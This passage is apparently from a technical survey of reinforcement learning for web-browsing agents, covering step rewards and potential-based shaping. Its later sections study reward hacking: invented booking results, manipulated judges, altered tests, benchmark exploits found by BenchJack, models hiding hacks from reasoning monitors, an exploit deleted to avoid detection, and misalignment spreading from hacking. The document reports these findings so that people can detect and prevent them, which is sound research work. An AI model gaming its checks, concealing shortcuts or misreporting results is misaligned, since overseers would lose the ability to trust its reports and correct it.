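On a replica site, a state check can read the database during the episode as well as at the end. Suppose the task is to create a playlist, add three songs and share it. Each of these five changes appears in the database as soon as the agent makes it, so the trainer can give a fifth of the reward for each and credit the turn that made it.

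This doesn't work as well for the hotel booking, because the database might not change until the agent presses the booking button. Developers can build a site that tracks more. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes ten self-hosted sites that run on an explicit model of states and transitions, which lets a program measure an agent's progress throughout an episode. The project uses these measurements to evaluate agents, but a trainer could turn them into rewards.

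In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that an agent taking a valid but unexpected route may miss milestones, and that the actions between milestones get no credit of their own.

On a live site, the Universal Verifier's process score could provide partial credit. The score is a single number for the whole attempt, so it can separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt, but it doesn't identify which turn went wrong.

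### Judging every action

Simple rules can score some actions. *TGPO* (2025) arranges the states that agents reach in a tree and uses it to estimate how far each state is from the goal. Its progress reward is

shortest possible route ÷ (steps taken so far + estimated steps remaining)

If the shortest route takes six steps, and the agent has taken four and still needs four, it earns 6/8. The method also subtracts 1 when the agent returns to an earlier state and adds 1 when a vision model confirms that the action had its expected effect.

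Whether a click worked is usually visible on the next screenshot, but whether it was the right click may not be. An agent could set every filter correctly while searching for hotels in the wrong town. Shang and colleagues therefore judge actions in groups:

1. A model divides the finished trajectory into groups of consecutive actions with the same purpose, such as setting the search filters.
2. It scores each action from 0 to 1, based on whether the action worked and whether it helped the group's purpose.
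3. It scores each group in the same way, based on whether the group achieved its purpose and helped the task, and revises these scores after seeing all the groups.
4. It combines the two scores:

step reward = action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score)

A perfectly executed filter in a useless group earns only 0.1.

On CUARewardBench, a set of human-labelled actions, this method matched the labels 81.2% of the time. Judging fixed windows of five screenshots lowered the figure to 73.4%. The method did worse on CUAStepBench, where people labelled every step. It found 57% of the wrong steps, but only 31% of the steps it marked as wrong were actually wrong. Used as a reward, it would often deny credit to good actions.

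### Web-Shepherd and its successors

A developer can also train a model, called a process reward model, to score steps. In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) trained the first one for web navigation on about 40,000 pairs of actions. Each pair contained a human expert's action and a different action that a model had proposed in the same situation.

Web-Shepherd first turns the instruction into a checklist, usually of three to five items. At each step, it writes feedback and estimates whether each item is complete or in progress. The score is the average over the checklist of

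P(complete) + 0.5 × P(in progress)

If one of four items is certainly complete, one is certainly in progress and two are untouched, the score is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.375.

Kim and colleagues used these scores to choose actions while the agent was working, without changing the agent. GPT-4o mini proposed five actions at each step, and the browser executed the one with the highest score. This raised the model's success rate on WebArena-Lite from 23.6% to 34.6%. Actions have to be scored before they are executed here, because the agent can't try several and keep the best when some, such as buying a plane ticket, can't be undone.

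The model also made mistakes. It gave a low score to a scroll that would have uncovered the needed information, and some checklists required filters that the site didn't have.

*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the checklist with a direct comparison. The model takes two proposed actions, generates principles for judging them in that situation, and selects one. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested it on 1,150 steps, each with one correct action and four wrong ones. WebArbiter ranked the correct action first 74.6% of the time on average across four environments, compared with 65.5% for GPT-5 and 43.3% for Web-Shepherd.

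Web-Shepherd, a step-scoring model, scored 73.7% on steps from Mind2Web, which supplied the sites in its training data, but only 25.5% on WorkArena's workplace software. Random guessing would score 20%. A trainer should therefore test a step-scoring model on the sites where the agent will practise.

The training pairs can also be too easy. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, found that only 24% of WebArbiter's pairs offered two actions of the same type on elements that were both on the page. In many of the others, a model could reject the wrong action just because its target didn't exist. They built harder pairs from recorded page elements, such as the 1984 and 2021 versions of the film *Dune*, and raised the share to 75%. Models trained on these pairs did better on average in the same test. Some labels may still be wrong, since the team discarded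 a pair only if a stronger model disagreed with its label in all five trials.

Kim et al. and Zhang et al. both left reinforcement learning with their models to future work. WebArbiter would be awkward to use as a reward because it needs two actions proposed in the same situation, and separate rollouts soon reach different pages. Web-Shepherd's score is easier to use, but using it directly as the reward at every turn would reward an agent for lingering on a nearly finished task.

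### Potential-based shaping

Shaping means adding extra rewards to guide learning. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of it leaves the best policy unchanged. The trainer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how close the state is to the goal. When an action leads from state *s* to state *s′*, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount γ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the result holds however poor the estimates are, provided that every final state in finite-length episodes has zero potential.

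The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. Over an episode, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state). This equals −Φ(starting state) because the final state's potential is set to zero. Every attempt at the task gets the same extra total, so their ranking doesn't change.

Suppose that choosing the dates in the hotel task counts as a quarter of the progress, setting the guest count as another quarter, and booking as the remaining half. An agent chooses the dates, sets the guests, accidentally clears the dates, chooses them again and books:

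| Turn | Progress afterwards | Reward if progress is paid every turn | Reward under shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose dates | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Set guests | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Clear dates | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Choose dates again | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Book and finish | 1 (potential 0) | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| **Total** | | **2.50** | **0** |

If the trainer rewarded progress every turn, the agent would earn only 1.75 without the detour, so the accident would increase its reward. Under shaping, both routes add 0 to the booking reward. Setting the final state's potential to zero also matters, because otherwise an agent that set the dates and guests and then gave up would keep 0.5.

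The equal totals have a consequence for GRPO. If the trainer adds the shaping rewards into one score per rollout, they cancel when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. To be useful, they have to affect individual turns, for example by crediting each action with all the rewards from that turn onwards. With γ = 1, this credit is

outcome reward − Φ(state before the action)

If an agent fails after reaching a potential of 0.5, its first action gets a credit of 0, and the action it took at 0.5 gets −0.5. A late mistake then lowers the credit for early actions much less.

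Most step rewards don't have this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which trajectory earns the most reward, while a bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that when a language model writes rewards without this restriction, its mistakes can change which policy is best. The theorem concerns only which policy is best, and doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy or find it faster.

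### Echoverse's reinforcement learning run

Pandya and colleagues used a judge model to reward individual steps and the database to check the outcome. They trained their supervised 9-billion-parameter agent further on the 353 tasks they had selected for difficulty, across five sites: the bank, the code-hosting site, the forum, the lodging marketplace and the music service. Each rollout could last up to 50 turns.

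The state check gave each rollout a trajectory reward of 0 or 1. GPT-4.1 then gave each turn a step reward of 0 or 1, using the screenshot from before the action with the click target marked. A turn scored 1 if it changed the page's state or address and the next turn built on that change. Repeated actions, errors, loops, aimless scrolling and stopping too early scored 0. GPT-4.1 had to compare consecutive screenshots and ignore the agent's own account of its actions.

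The two rewards have equal weight:

turn reward = trajectory reward + step reward

advantage = turn reward − average turn reward

The average covers every turn of all eight rollouts of the task. Pandya and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation.

Suppose there are only two rollouts of three turns each. One succeeds with step rewards of 1, 0 and 1, and the other fails with 1, 0 and 0. The six turn rewards add up to 6, so their average is 1:

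| Turn | Step reward | Turn reward | Advantage | Advantage without step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, turn 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Success, turn 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Success, turn 3 | 1 | 2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Failure, turn 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Failure, turn 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Failure, turn 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The update no longer reinforces the wasted turn in the successful rollout, and it no longer discourages the useful turn in the failed one.

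This step reward is not potential-based. Opening a menu and closing it again could earn 1 each time if the judge thought that each turn built on the last. Pandya and colleagues therefore added three safeguards:

- If the trajectory fails, the last turn's step reward becomes 0, so the agent can't earn it by guessing when to stop.
- Ending the task with a wrong result costs 0.1.
- Step rewards apply only during training, and the database check alone determines the score on held-out tasks.

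The third safeguard protects the measurement but doesn't affect what the agent learns. The first two apply to the end of the rollout, so a failed attempt keeps the step rewards from its earlier turns. The main incentive to finish is the trajectory reward, which adds 1 to every turn of a success. Suppose one rollout succeeds in five productive turns, while another makes 49 productive turns and then fails on the 50th with a turn reward of 0. Subtracting the average of 59 ÷ 55 = 1.07 gives each turn of the success +0.93 and each productive turn of the failure −0.07. But if every rollout fails, the update reinforces turns that look productive even if they don't help complete the task.

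After 50 updates, the score on 125 held-out tasks, 25 from each site, had risen from 58.8% to 68.0%, a gain of about 12 tasks. Each score has a standard error of a little over four points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The average training reward also rose, but because it includes the step rewards, it is weaker evidence that the agent completed more tasks.

Pandya and colleagues report no run without step rewards, so their result shows that the combined reward worked on these five sites, but not whether the step rewards contributed to the gain. A second run on the same tasks with only the trajectory reward would test this.

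### Comparisons with outcome-only training

Shang and colleagues did make such a comparison, on OSWorld tasks in the Chrome browser, a spreadsheet program and a presentation program. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with three different rewards and tested each trained version three times:

| Training | Average success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 2.9 |
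| GRPO with the outcome reward | 30.4% | 5.1 |
| Outcome reward and SeekJudge's step rewards | 31.4% | 5.5 |
| Outcome reward and grouped step rewards | 34.5% | 5.7 |

Most of the gain came from the outcome reward. The grouped step rewards added 4.1 points, or about six of the 140 tasks, 75 of which were also used for training. This improvement appeared in all three applications, but it was smaller than the variation between repeated tests of the same model. Scoring the steps in the background reduced rollouts per hour only from 92.3 to 87.9.

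The strength of the extra reward also matters. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an earlier version of the subgoal work on WebArena, presents MiRA, which rewards increases in estimated progress. MiRA is inspired by potential-based shaping but leaves out the discount in the formula. On WebArena-Lite tasks, agents scored 30.9% to 32.1% when the extra reward had a weight of 0 to 0.1, and 36.4% at a weight of 0.3. At much higher weights, the agents learned to pursue subgoals at the expense of finishing the task.

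## Reward hacking and how to catch it

MiRA's agents pursued subgoals instead of finishing the task because their reward gave credit for subgoals. Agents can also hack outcome rewards, because a verifier only approximates what the developer wants.

### A definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term a formal definition. They compare a true reward, which measures what the developer wants, with a proxy reward, which the trainer uses. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which both of these hold:

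average proxy reward of B > average proxy reward of A

average true reward of B < average true reward of A

Suppose agent A books the right hotel room in 40% of its attempts and admits failure in the rest. Agent B books it in only 30% and otherwise reports an invented booking number. A judge model passes every real booking, half of the invented numbers and no admitted failures. Agent A's average reward is 0.40, and agent B's is 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65, so training on these verdicts favours the worse agent.

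Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy is hackable if the agent can adopt any policy, including random mixtures of behaviour. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards scores every policy the same. When the agent can choose from only a limited set of policies, other unhackable proxies can exist.

In *The Verification Horizon*, a study of rewards for coding agents, the Qwen Team (2026) calls reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which guarantees only that a worse agent with a higher reward exists. A training run of limited length may never reach that agent.

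### Why training finds the verifier's mistakes

Suppose all eight rollouts of a task fail, but the judge wrongly passes one. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give a real lone success. If two rollouts had really succeeded, each would have received +1.73. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare mistake by the judge as strongly as a rare success.

If the judge's mistakes are random, each failed rollout is equally likely to be wrongly marked a success. Such mistakes make training noisier and slower, but they don't favour any particular behaviour.

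The result is different if the judge's mistakes depend on something the agent can repeat. Suppose the judge always passes an invented booking number, and every other rollout is an honest failure:

| Rollouts with an invented number | Advantage of each | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
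| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a reward hack most strongly when the hack is rare. Once it is common, training mainly discourages the remaining honest attempts. If all eight rollouts of a task use the hack, they get the same reward, and a trainer that discards groups with identical rewards drops the task, just as it would if the agent had mastered it.

The trick also weakens the signal from real successes. If one rollout books the room and another invents a number, both receive +1.73, whereas the real booking would have received +2.65 if it had been the only one rewarded.

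The agent has to find a trick by accident before training can reinforce it, but a large run includes many attempts. A typical OpenWebRL run has 43,200 judged rollouts, so a trick that the agent tries once in a thousand attempts would appear about 43 times even without reinforcement.

The Qwen Team distinguishes false positives, which come from gaps in a test, from reward hacking, in which the agent actively exploits a weakness. The distinction helps when reading a single trajectory but matters less over a whole training run, because the algorithm reinforces accidental and deliberate shortcuts equally.

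### The forms it takes on web tasks

The simplest form of reward hacking is to report an action that never happened, such as a booking that the site rejected. This can earn a reward from a judge model that relies on the agent's final answer, but a check of the site's state would find no reservation.

An agent can also sway a judge model, because the judge reads text the agent has written, and some of that text can affect the verdict without being evidence of success. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the manipulation of judge models among eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks. The Qwen Team found a milder version when training models to build web pages: agents could exploit length when judges inspected only the source code. The team's alternative is a judge that opens the finished page in a browser and operates it as a user would.

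In tasks that ask for information, an agent may find the answer somewhere other than the intended source, for example in a file that the developers left accessible. Whether this counts as hacking depends on the purpose of the task. A user who wants a museum's opening hours may not care which reliable page supplied them. But if the task is meant to teach the agent to use the museum's calendar, an agent that gets the answer from a search engine earns the reward without practicing that skill.

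The last form of reward hacking is to satisfy a loose check, for example by listing the price of every room. State checks don't prevent this, since they can be loose too. One way to avoid loose checks is to have one agent build the task and another write its check, as CUA-Gym does.

### OpenWebRL's weak judge

The clearest case of reward hacking in web training comes from OpenWebRL. Yang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning runs with three judges: GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter judge they had trained to imitate it, and Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model of the same size not trained as a judge. They tracked training reward and the agent's success rate on Online-Mind2Web, excluding tasks interrupted by problems such as blocked pages.

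With GPT-4.1 or the distilled judge, training reward and test performance both improved steadily and followed similar curves. With the untuned judge, the agent earned the highest training rewards of the three runs but did substantially worse on the test, so choosing a run by training reward alone would have selected the worst one.

Neither measure alone would establish reward hacking. A lenient judge gives high rewards from the start, even if the agent never learns to exploit it, and random verdicts can lower test success by slowing learning. Yang and colleagues call the combination clear reward hacking. That is the most plausible reading, but the curves don't show what the agent learned. It may have learned to invent results, write convincing answers, or stop early on pages that looked right.

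The judge's size can't explain the difference, because the distilled judge had the same number of parameters as the untuned one and gave a useful reward. Its training examples probably included many of the failed attempts that the untuned judge would have passed.

A gap between training reward and test success can have causes other than reward hacking. For example, a gap also appeared when Yang and colleagues made three passes over each batch of rollouts. A gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but finding its cause requires reading the trajectories.

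### What an auditor can exploit

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent looks for ways to get a high benchmark score without doing the tasks. The coding agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores an attempt. It then searches for eight kinds of flaw, which include letting the tested agent interfere with the scoring program, leaving answers where that agent can find them, and accepting results that it can alter. Finally, the coding agent builds a working exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

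BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. Most flaws affected either one task or the entire benchmark. Because one flaw that affects every task is enough to exploit the whole benchmark, the number of flaws is a poor measure of how exploitable a benchmark is. In WebArena, the main problems were answers the agent could access and weak text matching.

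A second coding agent then tried to repair the benchmarks. Its patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack searched again, it often found new ones. After one round, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. These four were better designed from the start. They kept the agent well apart from the scorer, scored predictably, and required answers in a fixed structure. Further rounds brought the share below 10% on all four, and WebArena and OSWorld reached zero within three rounds. The other benchmarks had flaws in their basic design that patches could not remove, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process.

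The audit shows what can be exploited, but not whether trained agents exploit it. BenchJack can read the benchmark's code and is explicitly told to find exploits, while a browsing agent in training sees only pages and has to discover a trick by chance. A count of zero exploitable tasks means only that BenchJack found no more exploits, and a different auditor might find some.

There is separate evidence, mostly from programming, that some models exploit scoring without such instructions. Wang and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR, which observed reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in more than 30% of evaluation runs. They also report that IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on a bug-fixing benchmark, copied existing fixes for about a quarter of its correct answers.

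### A second verifier

A trainer can detect reward hacking by scoring some rollouts with a second verifier that never affects the reward. If the second verifier and the training judge disagree more and more over time about which rollouts succeeded, the agent may be learning to exploit the training judge. A judge that makes mistakes at a constant rate should wrongly pass fewer rollouts as the agent improves, because fewer rollouts fail.

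Scoring 500 rollouts for this test would cost a little over $6 at the price Yang and colleagues paid for GPT-4.1's verdicts. On a replica site, a state check can serve as the second verifier alongside a judge model. Echoverse's rule that only the database check counts on held-out tasks has a similar purpose.

The second verifier needs different weaknesses from the first, because two judge models that accept the same kind of false report will agree that the task was done. The trainer should also avoid using the second verifier's score to choose among many versions of an agent, since repeated selection gradually favours versions that exploit that verifier too.

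### Reading the trajectories that earned a reward

People or models can also read successful trajectories to see how the agent earned its reward. How many they need to read depends on how common the reward hack is. If 2% of successful trajectories use it, a random sample of about 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one that does. At 1%, the sample needs to be about 300. It makes sense to concentrate on tasks whose success rate has suddenly jumped, and on successes that took unusually few steps.

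The Qwen Team ran an automated review of how Qwen-Turbo, one of its models, behaved on bug-fixing tasks. For each suspicious behaviour, the team measured how often it appeared and how often those attempts passed the tests:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | – | 60.0% |
| Retrieving the known solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up an external fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
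| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the fix to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Altering the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Altering the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Only the first two behaviours had above-average pass rates, so they are the most likely to spread in training, even though others were far more common. The team had already removed some leaks from these environments, such as later versions of the code, which may explain why searching the history no longer helped.

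These averages can be misleading because GRPO compares attempts at the same task. An agent might alter the tests mainly when a task is too hard for it. Those attempts would have a low pass rate overall but still pass more often than honest attempts at the same tasks. A trainer should therefore compare attempts that show a behaviour with other attempts at the same task.

The Qwen Team then used a model to screen out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, and also monitored the agent's behaviour. On three versions of SWE-bench, a bug-fixing benchmark, the rate of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If these rates are shares of the same tasks, the total score fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who compared only total scores would have rejected the better agent.

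### Planted loopholes

Reading trajectories requires someone to decide whether each shortcut counts as hacking. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid this by planting the loopholes themselves, so that a program can record when a model uses one. Their test, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, consists of text games such as Wordle and Battleship. Alongside each game, the model can open files, and some of the files contain one of four temptations:

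- the solution to the game;
- the game's source code, with a bug that the model can exploit;
- the opponent's instructions;
- a file through which the model can add text to what the opponent reads.

Across twelve models, an average of 17.2% of trajectories, each a series of three games, contained a hack. The average was highest for the bug, at 34.8%, and lowest for adding text to what the opponent reads, at 3.8%. How often a model used one loophole poorly predicted how often it used another. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited the bug in 28% of trajectories, and GLM-5.1 opened the solution file in 10% and the opponent's instructions in 60%.

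In further experiments on a smaller group of models, hacking generally became more common as the games became harder. This could worsen the problem with GRPO, because a single false success gets the largest advantage on a hard task. Explicitly banning hacking lowered the rate for all five models in that experiment but did not eliminate it. Telling the models that their existence depended on winning had little effect, though Claude and Gemini hacked slightly less.

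The program counts opening the solution file as a hack even if the model was only looking around, so the rates for that loophole may overstate deliberate cheating. Each model had only five trajectories per game, so small differences between models are unreliable. The tests used existing models playing text games, so the results don't show how often a browsing agent would hack or how training would change the rate.

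The method would be easy to adapt to a replica site. A developer could add a staff page that shows the answers to some tasks and isn't on any normal route through the site. The server's log would record every visit. If the developer tested each new version of the agent on this site, a rising number of visits would be an early warning of reward hacking. The page should be left out of training, or visiting it should earn no reward, because otherwise the agent would learn the behaviour that the test is meant to measure.

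### Audits before training and repairs during it

The most detailed account of prevention in a large training run comes from coding work. Xiaomi's LLM-Core team (2026), in *MiMo-V2.6*, describes two models trained by reinforcement learning mostly on programming tasks. Their recurring trick was to find a published fix for the bug they had to repair. The team took measures at several stages:

1. Before reinforcement learning, it trained the models on past cases of hacking in which the model recognises the faulty reasoning, corrects it and continues with the task.
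2. It removed leftover files and later code versions that could reveal a solution, restricted network access, and told the agents not to retrieve existing solutions.
3. It had a dedicated "hack agent" attack the prepared environments. The agent found many routes that the team had missed. The team closed them and ran the agent again, and repeated this until the agent found no working exploit in any environment.
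4. During training, it regularly audited trajectories and used the findings to improve the environments further.
5. On most of the coding tasks, a grading model compared the attempts in each group. If it confirmed that an attempt depended on a leaked or outside answer, the system set that attempt's reward to zero and recalculated the group's advantages.

With the last correction in place, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training for both models. Each update used about 25,000 trajectories, so 2% would be 500 hacks per update. The figure excludes any hacks that the grading model missed. The team had noticed a tendency towards hacking in early experiments. In a comparison of coding runs with and without the grading model, audits found that models trained without it increasingly used workarounds to pass tests, such as relaxing validation. But the team gives no rate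 of confirmed hacks for runs without these measures, so the size of their effect is unknown.

Suppose two of eight browsing rollouts pass, one honestly and one by hacking. Under the GRPO formula above, both get an advantage of +1.73. If the hack's reward is set to zero and the advantages are recalculated, the honest success gets +2.65 and the hack gets −0.38. But if the hack was the only pass in its group, all eight rewards become zero and the group has no effect, so the correction stops the algorithm from reinforcing the hack but doesn't discourage it.

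For the same reason, fixing a check achieves less late in training. If the agent already uses a trick in every attempt at a task, the corrected check fails all eight rollouts, and GRPO again provides no learning signal. The trainer would then have to return to an earlier version of the agent or give it new examples of success without the trick. It is therefore much easier to fix a check while the agent still makes some attempts without the trick.

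For tasks in simulated office environments, the Xiaomi team also tested its grading criteria on solutions it had built to look correct without solving the task. It added checks for unintended changes to unrelated files and databases. Both ideas would apply directly to a replica site, where Echoverse's comparison model currently accepts extra changes.

Network restrictions are harder to carry over from coding agents to browsing agents. A coding agent can often work offline, but an agent training on live sites needs the network to do its task. Its trainer could block known sources of answers, but not every page that contains one.

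### When training acts on the written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and they sometimes state that they are about to take a shortcut, which makes the reasoning useful for catching hacks. One case suggests that it is a mistake to penalise an agent for such statements. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

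The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while hacking-associated features became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126. The number of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

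Google also examined a comparable run in which the system that scored the model could no longer see its reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the first run. But the evidence is one comparison between two runs, and Google chose the first run for analysis after the fact.

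The safest arrangement for a browsing agent is to hide its reasoning from the verifier that assigns the reward and have a separate monitor read that reasoning. Developers can then use the monitor's findings to improve the check or repair the site. Echoverse's comparison model already works without the agent's reasoning.

Penalising actions instead of words doesn't remove the problem entirely. If the agent loses its reward only when a grading model detects a hack, training still favours hacks that are hard to detect. Wang and colleagues mention a case documented by Anthropic, in which its Mythos Preview model used an exploit and then deleted it to avoid detection. Closing the loophole removes the reward for both visible and hidden hacks.

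### Whether hacking spreads to other conduct

An agent that learns to fool one verifier might have learned a trick for only one kind of task, or it might become less trustworthy in general. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information about ways to hack rewards, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming environments that Anthropic had used to train its production models.

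As expected, the model learned to hack its reward. It also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and, when working as a programming agent, tried to sabotage code, including the study's own. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but the misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks.

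Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still hacked, but the behaviour no longer spread. This suggests that the spread depends on how the model interprets hacking in context, and that learning to hack is worse when the model takes it to be forbidden than when it has permission.

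That result complicates explicit bans, such as the one in the Xiaomi team's instructions. Bans made hacking less common in Roth and colleagues' experiments. But if an agent hacks despite a ban and the verifier rewards it, training reinforces disobedience as well as the hack. A ban is therefore safer when the trainer can also withhold the reward.

The Anthropic study shows that hacking can spread, but not how often it does in normal training. The researchers taught the model about hacks and chose environments where hacking was possible. An agent that discovers a minor trick by chance, such as listing every price on a page, may not learn anything broader from it.

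Later work adds related evidence but doesn't settle that question. Wang and colleagues cite *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) as finding that reward hacking can also arise from contaminated supervised examples. If this holds for browsing, a student model trained on trajectories filtered by a weak judge could learn to hack before reinforcement learning begins. Roth and colleagues found that in series of ten Wordle games with a shared memory, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again in the same series. This is a weaker kind of spread, because the model's weights didn't change and the later games offered the same loophole.

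None of the browsing projects described so far reports testing whether reward hacking leads to wider misconduct. Claude's attempts to get around restrictions on real websites show that browsing agents can misbehave, but Anthropic's account doesn't trace those attempts to hacks learned in training. A simple first test would be to compare OpenWebRL's two agents, one trained with the weak judge and the other with GPT-4.1 as the judge, on how often they invent results, ignore restrictions or conceal mistakes in tasks unrelated to their training.

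## Narrow training and how to test for it

An agent can earn its rewards by actually completing tasks and still do badly on websites it wasn't trained on. Training can fail in three ways that a rising score on the training sites won't reveal. The agent may learn skills that work only on those sites. It may pick up bad habits because the training sites are easier to use than real ones. Or it may lose abilities that the model had before training, such as general reasoning or caution with suspicious pages.

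A model trained only on a replica hotel site could learn that the guest box is the third field in the search bar, and then fail on a site that puts the guest count in a separate menu. If every button on the replica works on the first click, the model never needs to check whether a click worked, so it could report a booking that a real site rejected. If training rewards it only for finishing tasks, it could become more willing to enter a customer's card number on a fake page.

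Comparing scores from before and after training helps to distinguish these failures. A model whose skills are tied to its training sites improves on those sites and stays level on other sites. Bad habits or lost abilities can lower a model's score on other sites. Tests without a browser, such as mathematics problems, show whether the loss extends beyond web tasks.

### How far skills carry to other sites

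Supervised training in Echoverse nearly doubled the average score on its own test sets, but the gains on live sites were small. Pandya and colleagues attribute the small gains to how few of their training sites resemble those in the benchmarks. In an earlier, smaller experiment, they added their code-hosting site to the training mix, and the score on WebVoyager's GitHub tasks rose from 58.5% to 63.4%. These percentages are consistent with 24 and 26 successes in 41 tasks, and a difference of two tasks is weak support for their explanation.

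The CUA-Gym models show a similar difference. They gained 7.6 and 10.4 points on OSWorld-Verified, but only 3.7 and 2.0 points on WebArena. Their training environments included 16 desktop applications of the same kinds as OSWorld's, but none of the mock web applications copied a WebArena site. OSWorld therefore mostly tested new tasks in familiar kinds of program, while WebArena tested new sites. If Wang and colleagues ran all 812 WebArena tasks, the larger model's 2.0-point gain is about 16 tasks, and each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. They trained each of their largest models only once, so that gain could be chance.

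Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured transfer between environments that differ much more. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning in one of five environments at a time and tested it in all five: the WebShop store, a question-answering task with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table gives average scores in percent.

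| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training on WebShop raised scores by 57.9 points on WebShop and by an average of 4.8 points elsewhere. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score by almost two-thirds, possibly because BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step and WebShop doesn't. However, the same training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%, so this difference can't be the whole explanation.

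Skills carried over much better within an environment than between environments. When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. Testing an agent on harder tasks from the same site is therefore a poor way to predict how it will do on a different site.

### More sites or more data

Pandya and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data from the same twelve environments. Increasing the data from 6,400 to 20,000 trajectories kept raising the average score on Echoverse's own tests. On live sites, the WebVoyager score barely changed, from 54.8% to 55.6%, and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks, so a drop of that size is within the margin of error, but neither benchmark shows a clear benefit from tripling the data.

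When they increased the number of environments instead, the WebVoyager score kept rising and was highest with the full set. They conclude that a model can learn only a limited amount of transferable skill from each site, and that more practice after that only refines what it already does there. The results fit this conclusion, but adding a site normally adds its trajectories too, so the second experiment may not separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data.

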